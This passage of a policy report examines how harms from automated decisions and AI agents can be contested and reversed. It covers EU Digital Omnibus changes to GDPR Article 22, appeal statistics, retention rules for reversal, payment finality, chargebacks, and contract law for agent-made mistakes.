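The Council, which represents the member states, resisted. Its first compromise text, from February 2026, appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but brings back part of the Commission's idea in a recital. The recital clarifies that a decision doesn't have to be one that *only* automated processing could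 make.

A recital isn't binding by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. A judge who relied on this one could reach much the same result on contracts as under the Commission's wording. The main difference is that the article would still begin from a prohibition, so the company would have to justify relying on an exception.

The Council of the EU was due to settle its position in June, but *Digital Omnibus*, from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreement on 21 October, set out in document ST 14756/26. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the agreement's main points, including the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. Article 22 isn't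 among them, which suggests that the Council made no major change there after the spring, though the wording of the recital could still matter a great deal.

Parliament has not agreed its position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions in the civil liberties committee's earlier draft. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that Parliament had since paused the talks because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until Parliament has a position, so the current Article 22 remains in force.

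### Whether to permit more automation

Businesses want the change mainly because the present test of necessity is hard to apply. In theory, a person with enough time could make almost any decision that software makes. If that makes automation unnecessary, the contract exception covers very little, and a company that has to stop fraud within seconds can't know whether it is breaking the law. Automated decisions can also be faster and more consistent, and an honest customer benefits when a payment goes through at once. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects to the Council's general method of moving changes from the legal text into recitals. On this view, the Council has left interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

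Civil society groups reply that Article 22's necessity test is what makes a company think before it removes the human from the decision. EDRi (2026) calls the article one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards and argues that changing the test would weaken it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an EDRi policy officer, points out in *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* that payment and e-commerce companies already rely heavily on fraud analytics, behavioural modelling and credit scoring. A looser test would therefore affect ordinary customers and sellers.

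The Commission's package would also weaken employees' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026). Turki notes that Uber drivers used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. The package would let companies refuse requests they consider abusive, and a driver who can't get the data has little chance of showing that a reviewer's role was symbolic.

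The business side is right that necessity shouldn't mean that no human could do the job. But the test is still useful. In the marketplace example, it leads the company to look for a less drastic automatic step, such as holding a payout overnight, before it lets an agent close someone's business. If the recital survives, regulators could keep that benefit by asking whether a milder automated action would have worked as well, instead of whether an employee could have made the decision.

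The same package could also remove the seller's more practical protection. The Commission proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation. In April, a Council of the EU note proposed keeping the regulation's articles on contract terms, search rankings and differentiated treatment indefinitely, and repealing others in two stages. The article on suspensions was not among those to be kept indefinitely.

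## Can a complaint still change the outcome?

A legal right to complain helps the innocent seller only if someone can still put things right once the complaint is decided. Nobody seems to have published figures on complaints about AI agents, so the best evidence comes from US health insurance and European social media, where people challenge decisions in very large numbers. They often win, but most people with health insurance never appeal a denial, and some social media users who win get nothing back.

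### Four million refusals of treatment

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run plans under the US health programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval before some kinds of care, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%) of 52.8 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of these refusals led to an appeal, but insurers changed their decision in 80.7% of the appeals.

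That works out at about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Appeals therefore corrected about 9% of all refusals, and more than 3.6 million refusals were never challenged.

Appealed cases aren't a random sample of refusals, so the 80.7% doesn't mean that insurers got four out of five refusals wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 115 of the refusals and win 93. The insurer could have made 100 wrong refusals, with patients appealing nearly all of them, or 800, with patients accepting most of them.

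People are probably more likely to appeal when their case is strong, the treatment matters a lot, or their doctor's office has time for the paperwork. KFF also suggests that some first requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In those cases, the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence it had, and the appeal worked because it added new evidence.

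Appeal rates and success rates also differ widely between insurers. At Kaiser, 1.6% of refusals led to an appeal, compared with 19.9% at CVS Health. The success rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires approval for far fewer services. There, 6.4% of refusals led to an appeal in 2022, and only 28.7% of appeals succeeded.

### Complaints about social media

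The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. They can complain to the platform, and they can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers both routes. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin has published the largest figures of any single independent body, in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) and a November update, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

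| Who reviewed the decision | Cases behind the percentage | Share decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves, over two years | 165 million complaints | 30% |
| All independent bodies, first half of 2025 | Closed cases, from over 1,800 disputes | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions after seeing the content | 59% |
| The same, account suspensions only | Fewer than 150 decisions after seeing the content | 35% |
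| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 decisions after seeing the content | 74% |

EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre received 43,000 disputes, initially accepted about 19,600 as eligible, and made nearly 5,000 decisions in which reviewers could see the content. The 74% applies only to those decisions, so users won about 3,700 cases on the evidence. That is fewer than 9% of the disputes received, though some were still open.

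Most of the drop comes before any review, because the centre can take only disputes that fall within its scope and include enough information. Among the disputes it takes, missing evidence is the main obstacle. In the year to March 2026, the centre made 10,285 decisions, and in 7,378 of them (72%) the platform had not supplied the content. In such cases, the centre decides for the user by default, without judging whether the platform was right. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, the closest match to the seller's case. The centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but received the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms replied that they couldn't locate it. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two.

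A ruling for the user doesn't bind the platform either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, covers cases taken to User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and less than 7% of Meta cases. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in platforms taking dispute settlement bodies seriously.

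User Rights also shows each complaint to the platform before ruling on it. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision at that stage. The marketplace could do the same by having an employee look at the seller's documents the day they arrive, and starting a formal review only if that employee still thinks the suspension was right.

The number of complaints also depends on how hard it is to make one, so a company may receive few complaints just because its form is long. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Under one of them, users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If 5% of people gave up at each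 click, 90% would get through two clicks but only 36% would get through 20.

These percentages show that reviewers who see the evidence often disagree with the first decision, and that the evidence is often missing by the time reviewers ask for it. They can't be used to predict how often sellers would win against the marketplace's agent, because none of the decisions were made by AI agents.

### The seller's answer on day 50

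Suppose the marketplace's agent also deletes the seller's listings and customer reviews when it suspends the shop. The marketplace keeps a snapshot of the shop for 7 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent suspends the shop and deletes the listings and reviews |
| 3 | The notice reaches the seller |
| 7 | The marketplace deletes the snapshot |
| 20 | The seller complains, with a letter from the bank |
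| About 50 | The marketplace accepts the complaint |

Nobody has broken a deadline. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a company has one month to tell someone what it has done about their request, including a challenge to an automated decision. It can take two more months if the request is complex, which would move the answer to about day 110. The seller took 17 days to complain, which isn't slow for someone who was travelling and then had to wait for a letter.

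On day 50, the marketplace can still reopen the account and release the payout, but it can't restore the listings and reviews, because the snapshot that held the only copy has been gone for 43 days. The seller can write new listings, but a shop with no reviews will sell less than one with two years of good ones. At the 300 dollars a day used earlier, the seller has also lost 15,000 dollars in sales.

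### How long the means of reversal must last

The example gives a simple rule. Let *n* be the number of days before the person receives notice, *c* the days they take to complain, *d* the days the reviewer takes to decide, and *r* the days it takes to carry out the decision. The operator has to keep the means of reversal for a period *K* such that

*K* ≥ *n* + *c* + *d* + *r*.

With two days to restore the shop, the seller's case needs 3 + 17 + 30 + 2 = 52 days.

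An operator can't know in advance how long each person will take, so it should use the longest times it allows. These can be much longer than those in the example. The text of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, counted from the day they learn of a decision. It sets no fixed deadline for the platform to answer, so the table uses 30 days. The table then adds 14 days for the seller to apply to an independent body, which the DSA gives up to 90 days to decide.

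| Route | Notice | Time to complain | Time to decide | Time to restore | Keep the copy for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's case | 3 | 17 | 30 | 2 | 52 days |
| 30 days to complain, slowest answer the GDPR allows | 3 | 30 | 91 | 2 | 126 days |
| Six months to complain under the DSA | 3 | 183 | 30 | 2 | 218 days |
| The same, followed by an independent body | 3 | 183 | 30 + 14 + 90 | 2 | 322 days |

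The DSA's complaint rules cover suspensions for posting content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A marketplace might argue that they don't cover a suspension based on order patterns. If the rules apply, qualified staff must supervise the answer to a complaint, so the marketplace can't leave it to another agent. The seller could also take the dispute to an out-of-court body that handles marketplaces. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists one in Malta, called ADROIT.

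The rule applies to everything a reversal depends on, so a full reversal is possible only until the shortest period ends. If the fraud list lets members withdraw a report only within 30 days, a snapshot kept for 322 days won't help remove the report after day 30. The evidence also has to be kept as long as the data, or a reviewer will have nothing to check a complaint against, as happened to Appeals Centre Europe.

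Operators can also make *K* smaller. Sending the notice at once removes three days. A quick first look at the documents could settle many complaints within a week instead of a month. Cutting the time people have to complain would shorten *K* too, but it would disadvantage people who are ill, travelling or waiting for papers.

### Weighing the copies against privacy

A snapshot of the seller's shop contains personal data about the seller and the buyers, and the GDPR requires a company to erase personal data it no longer needs. A company whose agent acts on thousands of people would struggle to justify keeping every snapshot for 322 days in case someone complains.

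The GDPR allows a better arrangement. The duty to erase doesn't apply to data that is necessary for legal claims. People can also ask a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, if they need it for a claim. The company may then store the data but do little else with it. The seller could in principle have made this request on day 3 and saved the snapshot, but a seller who doesn't know about the snapshot or when it expires won't think to ask.

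So the hold should be automatic. The marketplace could keep every snapshot until the time to complain runs out, and after that keep only the ones in dispute. The earlier figures were 10,000 suspensions and 545 objections a year. If the process allows 3 days for notice, 30 to complain and 30 to decide, keeping every snapshot for all 63 days would take 630,000 days of storage. Keeping them all for 33 days and only the disputed ones for 30 more would take about 346,000, or 45% less.

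The marketplace can also store less in each snapshot. To restore the shop, it needs the listings, the reviews and the account's settings. For the twelve cancelled orders, it needs the order numbers, amounts and dates, but it has little reason to keep the buyers' home addresses once they have their refunds. Only the appeals team should be able to open the snapshot.

With these limits, there is a stronger case for keeping the snapshot than for deleting it after a week. The seller's data is usually most at stake, and the seller loses far more from the deletion than from a few months of locked storage. This argument is weaker for buyers, who gain nothing from the snapshot, and weaker still for sensitive data such as medical records.

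### Why some results have to stay final

By the time a complaint succeeds, other people may have relied on the action. Payment systems show how much a late reversal could harm those people.

Banks often settle many payments together. Suppose in one day bank A owes bank B 100 million euros, B owes C 90 million, and C owes A 80 million. They can settle just the differences, so A pays 20 million, and B and C receive 10 million each. If someone later cancelled A's payment to B, B would owe 90 million instead of receiving 10 million. B did nothing wrong and may already have lent the money to someone else. If B can't pay, C won't receive the money it is owed.

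Under a 1998 EU directive on settlement finality, a transfer that has properly entered a protected payment or securities system stands even if the bank that sent it then goes bankrupt. Nobody in the system can revoke it after the moment that the system's rules specify.

Bank customers face a similar rule, known as irrevocability. Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a customer generally can't revoke a payment order once their bank has received it. But if the payment is scheduled for a later date, the customer can revoke it until the end of the business day before. An operator can use this to create an undo window. If the agent schedules a supplier's payment for Friday instead of paying on Wednesday, the operator has until the end of business on Thursday to stop it. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, so any delay has to come before the agent sends the order.

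Stock exchanges cancel some trades, but only quickly and in extreme cases. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the prices of some US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash and let the rest stand, including some at very bad prices. Normally, a trader who wants a US exchange to cancel an obvious mistake has to ask within 30 minutes. After that, the other side can safely use the shares or the money.

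Finality helps ordinary people as well as banks. A small shop can ship a lamp on the day the customer pays only if it can count on keeping the money. If any payment could be reversed for up to a year, the shop would have to wait, charge more, or refuse customers it didn't know.

### Getting money back after a final payment

The law often leaves a payment in place and makes someone pay the money back separately. This compensating action doesn't disturb the settlement between the banks.

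If a thief makes a payment from someone's account, an EU bank normally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. Customers have to report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

Card chargebacks also cover disputes with a shop. A cardholder who paid for goods that never arrived complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank claims the money back from the shop's bank through the card network. The shop can fight the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. The networks commonly allow about 120 days for a claim.

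Regulation E, a US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, also covers the wait for a decision. When a customer reports an error, the bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can usually take up to 45 days, but only if it provisionally credits the customer's account within those 10 business days. The customer can spend this money during the investigation, and the bank can take it back if it finds no error.

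The marketplace could do the same with the seller's payout. After a complaint on day 20, the seller would have the money by about day 34, even if the review ran until day 50. The marketplace would risk losing 4,000 euros to a fraudster, so it might do this only for sellers whose documents pass a first check.

These rules suit stolen cards better than mistaken agents. Under Regulation E, if a customer gives someone the means to access their account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank login to pay a 200-dollar electricity bill, and it pays 2,000 dollars instead. The bank could argue that the customer authorised the agent and must ask the electricity company to return the extra 1,800 dollars. The customer could reply that the rule applies only to people, not to software.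 The rule wasn't written with AI agents in mind, so the customer can't count on a refund.

### Contracts that nobody meant to make

An agent can also commit its user to a contract. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal research service Trellis, allows two pieces of software to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms.

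Section 10 of the Act gives individuals a way out of some mistakes. Say a shopper types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated order form, and the form gives no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper can avoid the contract by meeting three conditions:

- telling the shop promptly about the error
- taking reasonable steps to return the goods, following any reasonable instructions from the shop
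- not having used the goods or benefited from them

The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. But the section covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's software. If the shopper's own agent orders 100 lamps, it is doubtful that the individual made the error. A shop can also keep most orders outside the section by adding a page that asks the buyer to confirm the order, and an agent with a mistaken plan will confirm it. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, but it is harder to use.

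The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed unexpected actions more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024. The text in UNCITRAL (2025) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties to a contract have agreed on another method. That person can't escape just because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, intended for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, adds an exception. The other party can't rely on the action if two things are true:

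1. The person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew this, or could reasonably be expected to have known it.

Suppose a shop's agent unexpectedly sells a 900-euro laptop for 9 euros. The buyer should realise that something has gone wrong and so can't hold the shop to the price. If the agent sells it for 750 euros, the buyer could honestly take that for a discount, and the sale stands. The rule releases a party from a deal only where the other side had no good reason to rely on it.

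A dispute in Singapore shows what can happen without such a rule. In 2017, software run by a trading firm, B2C2, sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market price on an exchange run by Quoine, after a fault at the exchange left few other offers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke Quoine's own terms, which made completed trades irreversible. The judges considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found he hadn't known that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake. The test in Article 8 is what the other party should have known, so a court applying it might have decided differently. B2C2 still didn't get the cryptocurrency back, because the trial court had chosen damages instead after prices rose so much.

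The model law has no force until a country adopts it, and companies can agree not to apply Article 8. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that the European Commission was considering whether to bring the model law into EU law or draft voluntary terms. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* explains that the institute is already drafting standard terms with UNCITRAL because legislation will probably take time. Online marketplaces could put these terms in their own conditions.

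### Payment schemes for agents

Companies launched several payment schemes for agents in 2025, and the ones that use cards mostly rely on existing dispute rules. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps records that can help either side in a dispute, including one that users sign to show what they have authorised. If an agent buys a desk lamp for 90 euros, this record supports the user if they signed for "a desk lamp under 60 euros", but the shop if they signed for "a nice lamp".

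In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published, the shop remains the seller of record, so a customer who wants a refund or a chargeback still deals with the shop. This is familiar and simple, but the shop may have to pay for the agent's mistake. Suppose the shop bought a lamp for 40 euros and sold it for 60. If the customer wins a chargeback and keeps the lamp, and the shop's bank charges a 15-euro fee, the shop loses 55 euros and has to sell three more lamps to recover the money.

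Coinbase's x402 takes the opposite approach. It lets agents pay with digital currency, and its designers present the absence of chargebacks as an advantage. That suits an agent buying a piece of data for a fraction of a cent, because handling a dispute would cost far more than the purchase. But if the agent bought a 900-euro laptop, the user would depend on the seller to agree to a refund.

An agent that misreads a clear instruction is the hardest case for any of these schemes. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, but the user never wanted it. If the shop refuses a return, either the shop or the user loses money, although the agent's developer is best placed to prevent the mistake from happening again. Developers could promise in their terms of service to cover purchases outside the signed instruction, up to a limit. A record like Google's would make this promise much easier to enforce,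 because both sides would have the same evidence of what the user asked for.

### What money cannot replace, and whom a reversal can hurt

Compensation works well for a wrong charge or a lost sale, but badly for losses that money can't reverse. KFF warns that patients who win an appeal may still have suffered from the delay. If an insurer approves chemotherapy six weeks late, for example, the cancer may have grown in that time even though the insurer now pays for the treatment.

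These cases need a second timing rule. If *h* is the number of days before the harm becomes permanent, the answer has to take effect by then:

*n* + *c* + *d* + *r* < *h*.

A longer storage period does not help meet this condition. If the seller's savings last 30 days, a perfect restoration on day 52 comes after the business has closed. The operator has to decide complaints faster, pause the harm during the review, or get a person's approval before the agent acts. For a disclosure, *h* is often close to zero, so only prior approval can help.

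Full reversal can also move the loss to someone who had no part in the mistake. The table gives some examples.

| What the agent did | What money leaves unrepaired | Who could lose from a full reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the best applicant for a job | The job and the career it might have led to | The person who got the job and has left their old one |
| Cancelled a hotel booking | Little, if there is a similar room nearby | The guest who now has the room |
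| Gave away a patient's place for an operation | Pain, or a worse outcome | The patient who now has the place |
| Removed a member from a waitlist | The member's place | Everyone who has moved up since |

For the hotel room, compensation is clearly better. Moving the new guest out would cost about as much as finding the first guest another room, and it would inconvenience someone who did nothing wrong. The job is a harder case, because damages don't replace a career, but dismissing the new employee would do to them what the agent did to the applicant. Offering the applicant the next suitable vacancy, with pay for the months in between, is probably the closest to a fair result.

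Compensation can go to someone other than the person who complained, as the operation example shows. If the first patient can't safely wait and the second can, the hospital should give the place back to the first and compensate the second for the delay. This is worth considering whenever the affected person's loss is permanent and the third party's isn't. It is also a reason to record who benefited from an agent's mistake, since the operator can't ask for their agreement or pay them without knowing who they are.

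Operators can reduce these conflicts by telling third parties when a result isn't final. The fraud list could mark each new report as provisional until the deadline for complaints passes. Another marketplace that read the report could hold the seller's payouts in the meantime, but it would have to keep the account and its reviews recoverable until the report became final. If the seller won, both marketplaces could reopen the shop, and nobody would have treated the accusation as settled.
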